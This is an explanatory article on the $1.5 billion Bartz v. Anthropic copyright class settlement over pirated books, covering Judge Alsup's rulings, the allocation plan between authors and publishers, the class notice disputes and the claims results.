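# Judge Alsup's review of the $1.5 billion Anthropic authors settlement

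## The lawsuit, the settlement and the court's duty to review it

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit over books that Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude, downloaded from online pirate libraries. It is a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sued on behalf of everyone in a defined group, the class. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. US District Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, postponed approval of the deal on September 8, 2025, then gave preliminary approval on September 25. He has since retired, the news agency AP (2026) reported, and his successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

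### From the complaint to the term sheet

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic on August 19, 2024. In his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Alsup described what the company had done. In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons" and bought millions of print copies. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic stored the pirated files and the scans in a central library and meant to keep them forever, including books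 it had decided never to train on.

Anthropic asked Alsup to rule before trial that its copying was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. In his ruling of June 23, 2025, Alsup applied the factors separately to each thing Anthropic had done with the books.

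Alsup held that training language models on the books was fair use. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy. They argued that trained models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright law does not guard against this kind of harm. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one and destroyed the original.

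Alsup did not extend fair use to the pirated library. Anthropic argued that it needed those copies for training, so the fair use of training should excuse the downloading too. Alsup treated the library as a separate use because the company had kept books it had no plan to train on, and he found that all four fair use factors weighed against Anthropic.

That did not yet make Anthropic liable. Only Anthropic had asked for judgment without a trial, so Alsup had to read the disputed facts in the authors' favor. He denied the company's request and ordered a trial over the pirated copies, where a jury would still have had to decide the facts. The record contained too little evidence for him to rule on any further copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training.

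The second large ruling came on July 17, 2025, in the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). The authors had asked to represent the owners of both pirated and scanned books. Alsup certified a single class, the owners of books that Anthropic took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and left out Books3 and the scans. A book also needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's equivalent) and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Timely registration lets an owner seek statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. Anthropic had objected that matching millions of files to their owners would be a nightmare. Alsup thought the identifiers and registration records made it manageable.

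Alsup defined the class to include both legal and beneficial owners of the right to reproduce a book. An author who signs that right over to a publisher in return for royalties gives up legal title but remains a beneficial owner. A single book will therefore often have at least two class members, the author and the publisher, and their contract may or may not determine each one's share.

The Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement* (2025) reported that trial was set for December. The plaintiffs' lawyers had until September 1 to file a full list of the books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). Anthropic had meanwhile asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Alsup's, to review the certification.

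The possible outcomes varied widely. Statutory damages run from $200 a work for an innocent infringer to $150,000 for a willful one, or from about $96 million to about $72 billion for the 482,460 books that the parties eventually listed. A jury finding that supported fair use would have left the owners with nothing.

The two sides signed a term sheet on August 25. The next day, in his *Order re Settlement in Principle* (2025), Alsup gave them until noon on September 5 to file the full agreement. He kept the trial date in case "the settlement craters". They signed the agreement on September 5.

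### What the parties agreed

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion in four installments: $300 million within five business days of preliminary approval, $300 million within five business days of final approval, and two payments of $450 million within 12 and 24 months of preliminary approval. The last two carry interest at the Treasury bill rate and come due sooner if Anthropic has a large enough share sale or stock market listing. Lawyers' fees, the cost of finding and paying class members, and any awards to the named plaintiffs come out of the fund. The rest is divided equally among the books, and each book's owners split its share.

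The parties expected the settlement to cover about 500,000 books, which gives the usual figure of $3,000 a book. Anthropic promised another $3,000 for each book above that number. The Works List, the closed list of books that the settlement covers, had 482,460 books, which raised the gross figure to about $3,100 each, as Alsup noted in the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025). The list is much shorter than the more than seven million downloaded copies because it excludes duplicates and books that did not meet the class criteria, especially the registration requirement.

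None of the money returns to Anthropic as long as the deal stands. Unclaimed money goes to the class members who did claim, and to a court-approved third party only if another round of payments would cost more than it distributed. Either side could terminate the agreement if the judge refused approval or an appeals court materially changed the judgment. Only Anthropic could also terminate it if owners withdrew more than a set number of books from the settlement. Termination would have reversed the payments and restored the class's claims.

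Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies derived from them, within 30 days of final judgment, except where the law requires it to preserve evidence. The agreement to destroy files does not cover the scans of purchased books, which Anthropic keeps, or Books3.

What Anthropic gets in return is the release, meaning the legal claims that class members give up. It covers past downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed books, and "use" includes training AI models. As Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* pointed out, this is broader than the piracy claim that was heading for trial. It has firm outer limits all the same:

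- It stops at August 25, 2025. Class members can sue over anything Anthropic does after that date, and the company gets no license for future training.
- It leaves out every claim about what AI models produce, past or future.
- It applies only to books on the Works List. The owner of an unlisted book gets no money and loses no rights.

The parties also agreed that the judge could narrow or broaden the release without giving either side grounds to walk away.

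Anthropic states in the settlement agreement that neither the LibGen nor the PiLiMi dataset, nor any portion of them, was in the training corpus of its commercially released large language models. The statement does not mention Books3. Alsup had written in June that Anthropic trained various models on parts of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. Both accounts can be true only if the company never commercially released the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic's statement is its own representation in a contract. Martínez-Olguín quoted it in the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) but made no finding about it. Press accounts tend to be less precise: AP described the settlement as payment for using pirated books to train Claude.

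### Why a judge reviews a deal that both sides want

By September 5 the people who had negotiated the deal all supported it, and so did the main trade bodies. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two firms Alsup had appointed as class counsel, included their praise in its announcement, *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, called the deal "an excellent result", and Maria Pallante of the Association of American Publishers thought it beneficial to all class members.

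Parties who settle an ordinary lawsuit seldom need a judge's permission, but a class settlement requires it because most of the people whose claims it ends took no part in it. They did not choose the lawyers, and many will not have known that Anthropic had their books or that anyone had sued. They still lose their claims unless they opt out by a deadline.

The lawyers who negotiated for the class have their own financial stake in the settlement. Class counsel had risked earning nothing, and their fee was to come out of the settlement fund, of which they could request at most 25 percent. A firm in that position can prefer a guaranteed settlement to a trial that might bring in far more or nothing, even when its clients would rather go to trial. A defendant cares about the total price and how many claims it resolves, and has little reason to care how the other side divides the money. Once both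 parties have signed, neither gains by showing the judge what is wrong with the deal.

That is why the Ninth Circuit has district judges look for signs of collusion. The usual signs are an outsized share for the lawyers, fees paid separately from the class's money, unclaimed funds that return to the defendant, and a "clear sailing" clause, in which the defendant promises not to contest the fee. Anthropic made no such promise and kept the right to challenge the amount.

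Class members' interests can also diverge without anyone acting in bad faith. The class representatives were Graeber and the companies of Bartz and Johnson. None was a publisher, although publishers own rights in many of the same books and compete with authors for the same $3,000.

### The stages of review

Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs a judge's review of a class action settlement. At the first stage, preliminary approval, the judge has heard almost entirely from the parties and must predict whether the court "will likely be able to" give the settlement final approval and certify the class for purposes of judgment. If so, notice can go out to class members.

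Class members have no formal choice at this point, though in this case they could leave their contact details on the settlement website. More than 49,000 people had done so by the time Alsup gave preliminary approval, according to Authors Alliance. A judge who is not satisfied can refuse approval, or postpone the decision and let the parties try again. Under the agreement, a refusal became grounds for termination only after any time the court allowed for a revised proposal.

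Next, the rule calls for the best notice practicable, including individual notice to every member the parties can identify through reasonable effort. People who receive it must then decide what to do, and in this settlement their choices had the following consequences.

| Choice | Money from the settlement | Right to sue Anthropic over past copying |
|---|---|---|
| File a claim | Yes | Gives it up |
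| Opt out | No | Keeps it |
| Object | Yes, with a claim form | Gives it up if the judge approves the deal |
| Do nothing | Only if a co-owner's claim names them | Gives it up |

Owners who wanted to opt out, or be excluded from the class, had to sign a separate request for each book because the agreement barred mass opt-outs. One owner's opt-out removed the whole book, so an author could take a publisher out of the settlement, or a publisher could take out an author, without the other's consent. To soften this, the parties added re-inclusion, which let an owner who had opted out bring the book back in within 30 days after the opt-out deadline. That second decision was final.

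A class member who objects stays in the class and tells the judge in writing what is wrong with the deal, whether that is the sum, the release, the fees or the way owners share the money. Under this agreement, objectors had to sign the objection personally, identify the book and explain their interest in it. Class members who missed the deadline lost the right to object and any right to appeal. People who opted out could not object because they were no longer part of the settlement.

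After the deadlines the judge holds a fairness hearing, at which objectors may speak if they have said in advance that they want to. To grant final approval the judge must find the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Rule 23(e)(2) breaks this into four questions:

1. Did the class representatives and class counsel represent the class adequately?
2. Did the parties negotiate at arm's length?
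3. Is the relief adequate, given the cost and risk of going to trial?
4. Does the deal treat class members equitably relative to each other?

Final approval ends the lawsuit and binds everyone who stayed in the class, including objectors who lost and people who never read the notice. An objector can still appeal the judgment, so the release takes effect only on the agreement's Effective Date, one business day after the time to appeal runs out or the last appeal against the judgment ends. An appeal over lawyers' fees alone does not delay it. Anthropic had to keep paying its installments into the fund regardless of any pending appeals.

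## Alsup's objections and his preliminary approval

The parties submitted their agreement on Friday, September 5, 2025. Alsup responded on Sunday in the *Order re Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025), writing that he was "disappointed" by how much class counsel had left for later. They had not finalized the Works List, the Class List (the names of the books' owners) or the claim form. For books with several owners, they still had to decide who would learn of a co-owner's opt-out or claim, whether one owner could act for the rest, how the owners would divide the money and who would settle their disputes.

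Class counsel proposed to draft these rules with an Author-Publisher Working Group and the mediator, former judge Layn Phillips, then let Anthropic challenge the drafts and have Alsup rule by October 10. Alsup replied that he needed the rules before he could grant preliminary approval. He kept the next day's hearing and ordered the coordination counsel to attend. Class counsel had brought in these outside law firms to deal with authors and publishers, but the court had never appointed them. He also "strongly recommended" that Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild and Maria Pallante of the Association of American Publishers (AAP) attend, and both did.

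### The hearing of September 8

The hearing lasted 54 minutes. *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Alsup said in court he was denying the motion without prejudice, which meant the parties could try again. The court's minute entry, reproduced in *Shocker* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025), uses the word "postponed" instead. The practical difference was small because Alsup set a second hearing for September 25. "We'll see if I can hold my nose and approve it," he said, according to *Judge skewers $1.5B Anthropic settlement in pirated books case over AI training* (AP, in the North State Journal).

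Alsup objected in part that the deal was "nowhere close to complete", and said he felt "misled". In his experience, lawyers in many class actions stop caring once they have agreed on the money, and class members "get the shaft". Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey, a lawyer for the class, replied that this was "not an under-the-radar warranty case" and that front-page coverage would bring in claims.

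Alsup also feared that lawyers were working out how to divide the money and would force their plan "down the throat of authors". A single split for every book would override any contract that gave an author more. Alsup instructed that the process should "not force every author to do the same thing" and "not require any global deal", according to the transcript that class counsel later quoted.

Alsup suspected the Guild and the AAP of working "behind the scenes" in ways that might push authors into a settlement they did not fully understand. He complained of "hangers on in the shadows" and an "army" of extra lawyers, whom he said he would not pay from the fund. Nelson answered that class counsel needed the two groups' help with complicated ownership questions. Rasenberger told Publishers Weekly that the Guild was "confused" by the accusation. She said it would be an informational adviser to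 the working group and would not profit from the settlement. Pallante said that Alsup had "demonstrated a lack of understanding of how the publishing industry works".

Two weeks later, class counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025) gave a longer defense. The original lawsuit was only for authors. Alsup's July ruling added publishers to the class with a trial only months away, so class counsel invited Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak to coordinate with the publishers. Those firms prepared publishing executives to testify, joined the settlement talks and helped match books to registration records, which made the Works List about 20 percent longer. On the authors' side, the Guild read scores of publishing contracts to learn how they usually divided money recovered from infringers. Neither the Guild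 nor the AAP took payment.

The evidence for the publishers' contribution came largely from a declaration by the two firms, and it doesn't fully address Alsup's concern. Authors and publishers both gained from a bigger total, but once Anthropic had agreed to the total, any increase in one group's share reduced the other's. Oppenheim + Zebrak's regular clients included the AAP and many book publishers. Whether authors had reason to worry depended on the rules for dividing the money, which nobody had written by September 8.

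Alsup's remaining worry was for Anthropic. He said a company that pays $1.5 billion should get "a clean bill of health" and should not face new lawsuits "coming out of the woodwork". Nelson put the list at about 465,000 books. Alsup wanted a firm assurance that it would not keep growing and ordered a final version within a week. Pallante, who wanted the list to be complete, called his reluctance to allow more time "troubling". The final corrected list had 482,460 books, as Cader (2025) reported in *More Anthropic Settlement Documents and Answers Take Shape*. That was still below the threshold for extra payments, so Anthropic paid nothing more, and the gross amount per book fell from about $3,225 to about $3,110.

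### The written questions

Alsup followed the hearing with two sets of written questions. The first, on September 10, had 17 questions, with answers due by September 23. Cader's *Judge Alsup's 17 Simple Settlement Questions* (2025) reports that they covered problems such as conflicting claims to the same book and books with several authors. Alsup also asked what would happen if co-owners disagreed about joining, and whether the release covered the scanned books, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted in *Judge Alsup picks apart inconsistencies and gaps in Bartz's proposed settlement process*.

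A week later he sent 17 "further questions", bringing the total to 34. In one, quoted in Cader's *Judge In Anthropic Case Has More Questions, and Suggestions* (2025), he described a book claimed by a writer, an employer of writers, an old publisher and a new publisher, and asked when and how each would learn of the others' claims. The figure of 33 comes from an early post on the site Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup picks apart Bartz's proposed settlement process*. The site gave 34 when it covered the answers.

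Those answers ran to 50 pages, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Bartz v. Anthropic answer Judge Alsup's 34 questions* (2025). The parties also rewrote a summary of the case that Alsup had drafted for the class notice, dropping the word "pirate" and his account of how Anthropic built its library. The day before, class counsel had filed their brief and a distribution plan, supported by 16 sworn declarations (Lieff Cabraser, 2025). Several authors' organizations and the AAP endorsed the plan.

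### Dividing the money between co-owners

At the first hearing, Alsup described the claims process he wanted. The *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025) adopted his approach to opt-outs but differed from the rest of what he had described.

| Issue | What Alsup asked for on September 8 | The plan he accepted on September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the settlement | Every owner of a book must opt in | One owner's claim is enough, and the administrator notifies the others |
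| One owner opts out | The whole book leaves the settlement | The same, but that owner can bring the book back |
| Owners disagree about their rights | They go to state court | A special master makes a final decision |

Pallante had called Alsup's version "unworkable" and predicted years of lawsuits between authors and publishers. She had a point, because his first rule, taken literally, would have let one untraceable co-author keep everyone else from being paid. His third rule would have sent people to court over a few thousand dollars at most, usually less than the lawsuit would cost.

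For trade and university press books, the plan offers an even split between the author's side and the publisher's side. If a university press book with three co-authors received $3,000, each co-author would get $500 and the press would get $1,500. Class counsel said the split reflected a common term in such contracts, but they could not have reviewed every contract, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025). Any owner can reject the split and claim a different share with supporting documents. A sole owner, such as a self-published author or a publisher that commissioned a work for hire, receives the whole award.

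Contracts for textbooks and other educational works vary too much for a standard split, so the owners of these works state in good faith what share they think they are due. They need to send documents only if a co-owner disagrees. Whether a book is labeled educational therefore affects how its owners claim. In November, class counsel reported that a coding error had left about 0.8 percent of the listed books, close to 4,000, without that label.

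When one owner files a claim, the settlement administrator notifies every other known owner of the book, who can then file their own claims within 70 days or by the general claims deadline, whichever is later. An owner who never files still gets a check for the share shown on the co-owner's approved claim. If the owner hasn't cashed it within 18 months of final approval, the money goes to the co-owner who filed. Class counsel credited the publishers' lawyers with the idea of paying owners who do not file.

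Authors Alliance thought this was better than paying only those who filed, but expected publishers to do better than most authors. Publishers keep better records and can afford to argue over contracts. An author who has lost her contract, or doesn't want to fight her publisher, will probably accept half. For educational works, a publisher could claim a large share without showing a contract and receive it if the author didn't respond. The plan follows contracts, as Alsup had demanded, but owners have to assert their rights under them.

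### A disputed book, step by step

Suppose $3,000 is left for a novel after fees and costs. The author says her contract gives her all the money recovered from infringers, but her publisher wants half.

1. The author files a claim. She declines the even split, enters 100 percent for herself, attaches the contract and gives the publisher's contact details.
2. The administrator notifies the publisher. If the publisher doesn't file in time, the administrator works from the author's claim, and the publisher can no longer contest the division.
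3. The publisher files and chooses the even split. It need not attach a contract to do so. Because the author has declined that split, it does not take effect automatically.
4. The administrator shows each side what the other has claimed and tries to broker an agreement. The disputed money stays in an interest-bearing escrow account.
5. If they still disagree, the special master reads the contract and decides. The author gets $3,000 if her reading is right. If the special master sides with the publisher, each gets $1,500.

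The result could be different if the publisher filed first and the author did nothing. The administrator would send her a check for $1,500, and she would have lost the right to ask for more. If she never cashed it, her publisher would eventually receive the full $3,000.

An author whose contract has ended would follow a slightly different process, because she can claim to be the sole owner. The legal blog Scrivener's Error (2026) gave the example of a contract that expired in 1996, long before Anthropic copied the book. The publisher could still dispute her claim, and the special master would then decide whether the publisher had any rights left.

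Co-owners began comparing their claims in September 2026, when the administrator sent each claimant a summary of what the others had asked for. They had 30 days to resolve their differences, which was later extended to 60, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

### The special master

Alsup had been uneasy about letting anyone but a judge decide these disputes. *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that he accepted the arrangement on September 25 on condition that the lawyers explain it clearly to class members. He provisionally approved class counsel's candidate, the attorney Naomi Jane Gray, but wanted a declaration that she was qualified and had no conflict of interest.

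Class counsel then asked to replace her with another attorney, Theodore K. Cheng, "to avoid the appearance of a potential unforeseen conflict". Alsup at first refused in his November 7 *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master* (2025), calling Cheng's declaration too thin and his $1,000 rate too high. Harold McElhinny, who had already served as a special master in the case, was willing to do the work for $500 an hour. Alsup left class counsel free to propose Cheng again with a fuller declaration. He appointed a special master on November 25, and the Daily Journal's *Judge allows Anthropic author settlement to proceed after case reassignment* identified Cheng as the special master.

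The November 7 order also made the special master's decisions final. They bind everyone with a claim to the book, and nobody can appeal them. Scrivener's Error described the role differently, as making recommendations to the judge. Alsup struck out class counsel's assurance to class members that they would never have to answer a rival's demands for evidence, and he let the special master order limited disclosure where there was a clear need. Claim forms and supporting papers stay confidential, though people in other lawsuits can seek them by court order. The list of who receives how much will be public.

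### Why Alsup found the settlement fair

The second hearing took half an hour. Alsup gave preliminary approval to the settlement, the distribution plan and the notice plan. "I do want to say this is a fair settlement," he said, then qualified the remark by adding, "At least it meets the preliminary approval standard." The Daily Journal's *Judge grants preliminary approval of $1.5B Anthropic AI copyright case* (2025) recorded both remarks.

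Alsup again raised the worry that day that publishers could exploit his opt-out rule. A publisher with 400 listed books could withdraw them all, leaving their authors without payment, and then offer to bring the books back if the authors gave up some of their money. Class counsel said they knew of no publisher planning this, but Alsup still insisted on "no side payments, no side agreements". The class notice prohibits owners from bargaining over re-inclusion, and authors can report such demands to the court. The ban does not stop a publisher from opting out and staying out.

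Nelson defended the settlement amount by pointing out that class members could have ended up with nothing. Alsup agreed and added that Anthropic might have bought some of the books for as little as $1 each. That comparison makes the settlement look more generous than it is, since copyright law sets statutory damages well above the price of a used book.

In his *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* of October 17, Alsup used a better test, weighing the settlement against the risks of continuing the case. He thought the authors had a strong case on the downloading, but they would have had to prove it to a jury, and fair use was still unresolved. Anthropic could also have tried to reduce the damages by showing that it reasonably believed its copying was fair. Disputes over who owned the books might have broken up the class, and either side could have appealed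 the result.

Alsup compared the settlement's roughly $3,000 per book, before fees and costs, with the range of statutory damages. It was four times the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement, which was also the most common award in a study that class counsel had cited. It was 15 times the $200 minimum for innocent infringement and 2 percent of the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. A verdict of $750 for every book on the Works List would have totaled about $362 million, less than a quarter of the settlement. The comparison shows that the class got far more than the least it could have won at trial, without the risk of losing. Alsup did not estimate how likely a jury was to find willfulness, so the comparison doesn't establish the expected value of a trial.

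Alsup also checked the agreement for the signs of collusion that the Ninth Circuit tells courts to look for, and found none. He judged the notice plan to be the best practicable.

Alsup reasoned that every book should receive the same award because Anthropic had pirated them all in the same way. A bestseller therefore receives no more than an obscure monograph. Co-owners of a book might end up with different amounts, but he considered the split a matter between the co-owners that was "largely collateral" to the case against Anthropic.

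The closed Works List answered Alsup's earlier concern about new lawsuits. Without it, the owner of a missing book that fit the class definition might have received no notice, and a later court would have had to decide whether the settlement had ended that owner's claim. With the class limited to listed books, Anthropic knows which claims it has settled and which owners can still sue. At Alsup's suggestion, the parties also agreed that every listed book met the registration and publication requirements, so claimants only have to prove that they own the rights. Martínez-Olguín kept this class definition in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*.

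The list left some authors out because their publishers had failed to register the books in time. Publishers Weekly called missing registrations a "sore spot" for authors, agents and publishers. Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for the lost awards, according to the Authors Guild, which hoped other publishers would do the same.

Alsup's one reservation about the class itself was that no publisher served as a representative. He thought the authors had so far represented the whole class, since authors and publishers both wanted to protect their copyrights from unauthorized copying. But he accepted that the absence of a publisher "might be a problem", and that the absence of a representative for authors or publishers of some particular kind of book could be one too. He wrote that any such problem would surface during the claims and objections process.

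## Notice to class members, opt-outs and claims deadlines

Alsup made his preliminary approval depend on changes to the class notice. Over the next two months he rejected several drafts and ordered class counsel to take down most of the settlement website.

In his October 17 opinion, Alsup explained the "best notice practicable" standard through two Supreme Court cases. In *Mullane* (1950), the Court asked whether the sender had chosen a method that someone who really wanted to reach the absent person might use. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), it also considered what the sender did after learning that a notice had failed. Because the test concerns the sender's effort, a settlement can bind a class member who never received a letter.

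### How the plan worked

JND Legal Administration, the settlement administrator, carried out the plan that Alsup approved:

1. **Finding owners.** JND began with Copyright Office registrations and commercial book records. It added contact details from the Authors Guild, other writers' groups and more than 170 publishers, and searched the web for the rest.
2. **Letters and emails.** Each identified owner with a postal address was to get a booklet of questions and answers by first-class mail, along with a bookmark-sized summary. Emails were shorter because a long one might trip spam filters.
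3. **Failed deliveries.** The plan set out what JND had to do when a letter came back or an email bounced or went unopened. It also required further steps if claims fell below expectations, which Alsup regarded as a sign that notice might have failed.
4. **Advertising.** JND planned nearly 100 million online ads, enough for 95 percent of class members to see at least one, and bought space in publications that authors and publishers read.
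5. **Follow-up notices.** Anyone who opted out or filed a claim had to name any other owners they knew of. JND then looked for those people and told them what had happened to the book. It also notified them if someone brought the book back into the settlement.

Owners could file claims for weeks after the opt-out deadline. If JND found a co-owner only through a claim filed in those weeks, the follow-up notice would arrive too late for the co-owner to opt out, though they could still claim money. Alsup accepted this because he thought JND would by then have made every reasonable effort to find people.

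Alsup also held that each letter could include a good summary instead of the complaint itself, with the full complaint available on request. Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act provides for written notice to people whose interests a copyright case is likely to affect, and mentions a copy of the complaint, but no appeals court had decided what that required.

### Alsup's corrections to the notice

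An early version of the *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called a valid claim form "the only way to guarantee" payment. Nobody could guarantee payment because the settlement still needed final approval. The same version ended with a line in capitals asking readers not to contact the court, although objectors had to write to it. In October, Alsup told class counsel to fix the remaining "guarantee" language and stop discouraging contact with the court.

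Class counsel then made further changes without asking Alsup and put a revised version online. In his November 7 order, Alsup struck or rewrote several passages. One warned that owners who missed the claims deadline would have to accept whatever division resulted from other people's claims. Alsup thought this might push an owner into filing when she would rather opt out. The passage also omitted the fact that she would get a second chance to claim if a co-owner filed. He barred claim aggregators, which file on other people's behalf, and required class members to sign their own forms.

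Alsup finalized the text of the long notice on November 18, in his *Further Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice* (2025). The draft required owners to describe their rights in a book when they opted out but not when they rejoined the class, although the settlement agreement required it for both. Alsup wrote that this made it "hard to get out but easy to get back in". He also barred class counsel from removing authors' real names from the online Works List on request. An author could ask him to hide a name only if the copyright registration showed only the pen name, and would need a compelling reason. He added that this was final.

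Two days later, Alsup addressed the website and the email in his *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* (2025). He wrote that the whole process steered people toward claims and away from opting out. The homepage had a prominent button for filing a claim and none for opting out. Class counsel had promised an online opt-out form, but there wasn't one. The line asking people not to contact the court was still on the site a month after he had objected to it. In the draft email, a number for filing a claim appeared above the greeting, and the web address for opting out contained a stray space that broke the link.

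Alsup ordered class counsel to disable the claim form immediately and strip the site down to the approved notice and the main case documents. Before restoring anything, they had to make claiming and opting out "equal in dignity". Every claim button needed an opt-out button nearby, and the opt-out form had to be as easy to use as the claim form. Visitors had to see all four options and their consequences before they reached any button. He set a deadline of 7:30 a.m. on November 25.

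Class counsel had revised the class website by November 24, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsel revamps class website* (2025). A new page, Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Learn About Your Four Options and Due Dates*, listed class members' four options together.

Class counsel had reasons to prefer claims to opt-outs. A high claims rate would help them win final approval, and too many opt-outs would have let Anthropic terminate the deal. For an owner with no plans to sue, filing a claim was also the surest way to get any money. But Alsup thought people who used the old claim form would probably never realize they could opt out. For earlier visitors to the website, he had ordered only a statement at the top of the mailed notice that some answers on the site might have changed. People who had already filed claims could still withdraw them and opt out before the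 deadline.

### The dispute with ClaimsHero

Alsup made class counsel give opting out equal space while also criticizing ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm that urged authors to opt out. On November 4, class counsel complained that the firm was tricking people into leaving through an "aggressive social media advertising campaign" (Varona, 2025, *Anthropic Deal Opt-Outs May Have Been 'Lured,' Authors Say*). At a hearing on November 13, Alsup said the firm seemed to be "trying to trick people" for a "quick buck" (Eslinger, 2025, *Anthropic Judge Rips Opt-Out Law Firm As 'Quick Buck' Ploy*).

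In his November 18 order, Alsup wrote that at least one outside firm, which he did not name, was suggesting it could get authors a better result than the settlement. That was possible in principle, since a jury could have awarded far more than the settlement paid, but it could also have awarded nothing. Alsup advised anyone tempted by such an offer to check the firm's record in court.

Judge Alsup held a second hearing, lasting nearly four hours, on November 25. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams ‘Hold-Up Artist’ in $1.5 Billion Anthropic Pact* (2025) reported that he called ClaimsHero's advertising a "bait-and-switch". He thought authors could believe they were signing up for a cash award when they were leaving the settlement for a lawsuit that might never happen. He ordered the firm to warn prospective clients that they could end up with nothing. He also threatened to refer ClaimsHero to federal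 prosecutors if it sought a "sweeter deal" from Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *At 4-hour hearing Judge Alsup rebukes ClaimsHero for “bait-and-switch” pitch*. Anthropic's right to terminate the settlement might have given a firm with enough opt-outs some leverage.

Nobody had sued or charged ClaimsHero, and Alsup had voiced his suspicions before he heard evidence. Class counsel, who wanted owners to stay in the class, had made the complaint. They later acknowledged that outside firms' campaigns, though sometimes misleading, had given class members more information about their options. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* noted that some people who opted out did go on to sue Anthropic.

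### How the deadlines moved

| When the schedule changed | Last day to send first notices | Opt-out deadline | Claims deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | November 24, 2025 | January 7, 2026 | March 23, 2026 | |
| November 20, 2025 | December 1 | January 15 | March 30 | Class counsel needed time to correct and mail the notice |
| Early January 2026 | | January 29 | | Both sides asked for more time |
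| Late January 2026 | | February 9 | | The class had received no notice of the previous extension |

Alsup granted the first extension reluctantly. Class counsel had told him that JND needed 10 days to mail the notice, then said 14 and asked for 22. In his *Order on Joint Motion to Extend the Notice Deadline* (2025), he called the requests unreasonable and allowed seven days. That would have moved the opt-out deadline from January 7 to January 14, but Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Key Dates* listed January 15. Alsup's list of extended deadlines did not include objections, which were also due on January 7. Susman Godfrey, Lieff Cabraser and Anthropic's *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) nevertheless used January 15 for both. Both deadlines were later moved to January 29 and then to February 9.

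Class counsel requested the January extension in a status report to Martínez-Olguín after she took over the case, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsel gives status report to Judge Martínez-Olguín* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to it. Alsup wrote a memorandum about the lawyers' fees on December 23, shortly before the request. The parties gave no reason for the extension when they summarized the new dates for Martínez-Olguín, and the timing alone does not show that Alsup prompted it.

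Judge Martínez-Olguín then had them arrange one more extension of the opt-out deadline and tell the class about it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín will allow extension to opt out in Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).

### Who received notice and who responded

JND found contact details for 594,945 potential class members, who were connected to all but 86 of the 482,460 listed books. By March 19, 2026, it had mailed 419,985 letters, of which 71,159 came back and 9,394 were sent again. It had also sent 293,515 emails, of which 22,782 failed. These figures come from Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026).

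For 99.5 percent of the books, at least one potential owner received a notice that did not come back as undeliverable. Of the individual potential class members, 506,194, or about 85 percent, received such a notice. In her final approval order, Martínez-Olguín compared the results with the 70 to 95 percent that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, considers reasonable, and the figure for individuals falls within that range. Neither figure shows how many people opened the letter or email.

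Owners had claimed about 54 percent of the listed books by March 19. By April 16, after the deadline, they had claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3 percent. Class counsel had said in March that some of the largest class members had not yet filed, which may explain much of the jump.

Few class members opted out. Lawyers had counted 86 opt-outs covering 208 books by January 14, according to The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Tracker*. The final count was 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 books, about 0.37 percent of the list. Many of those who opted out may therefore have used the extra weeks, though some of the increase could reflect processing delays.

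Martínez-Olguín called the response "overwhelmingly favorable", which it was by the usual standards of class actions. However, the 91.3 percent claims rate is the share of books with at least one claim, and class counsel supported it by citing a case in which 9.26 percent of class *members* had filed. A publisher could add thousands of books to the total even if none of its authors filed, so the rate doesn't show how many authors took part or approved of the deal.

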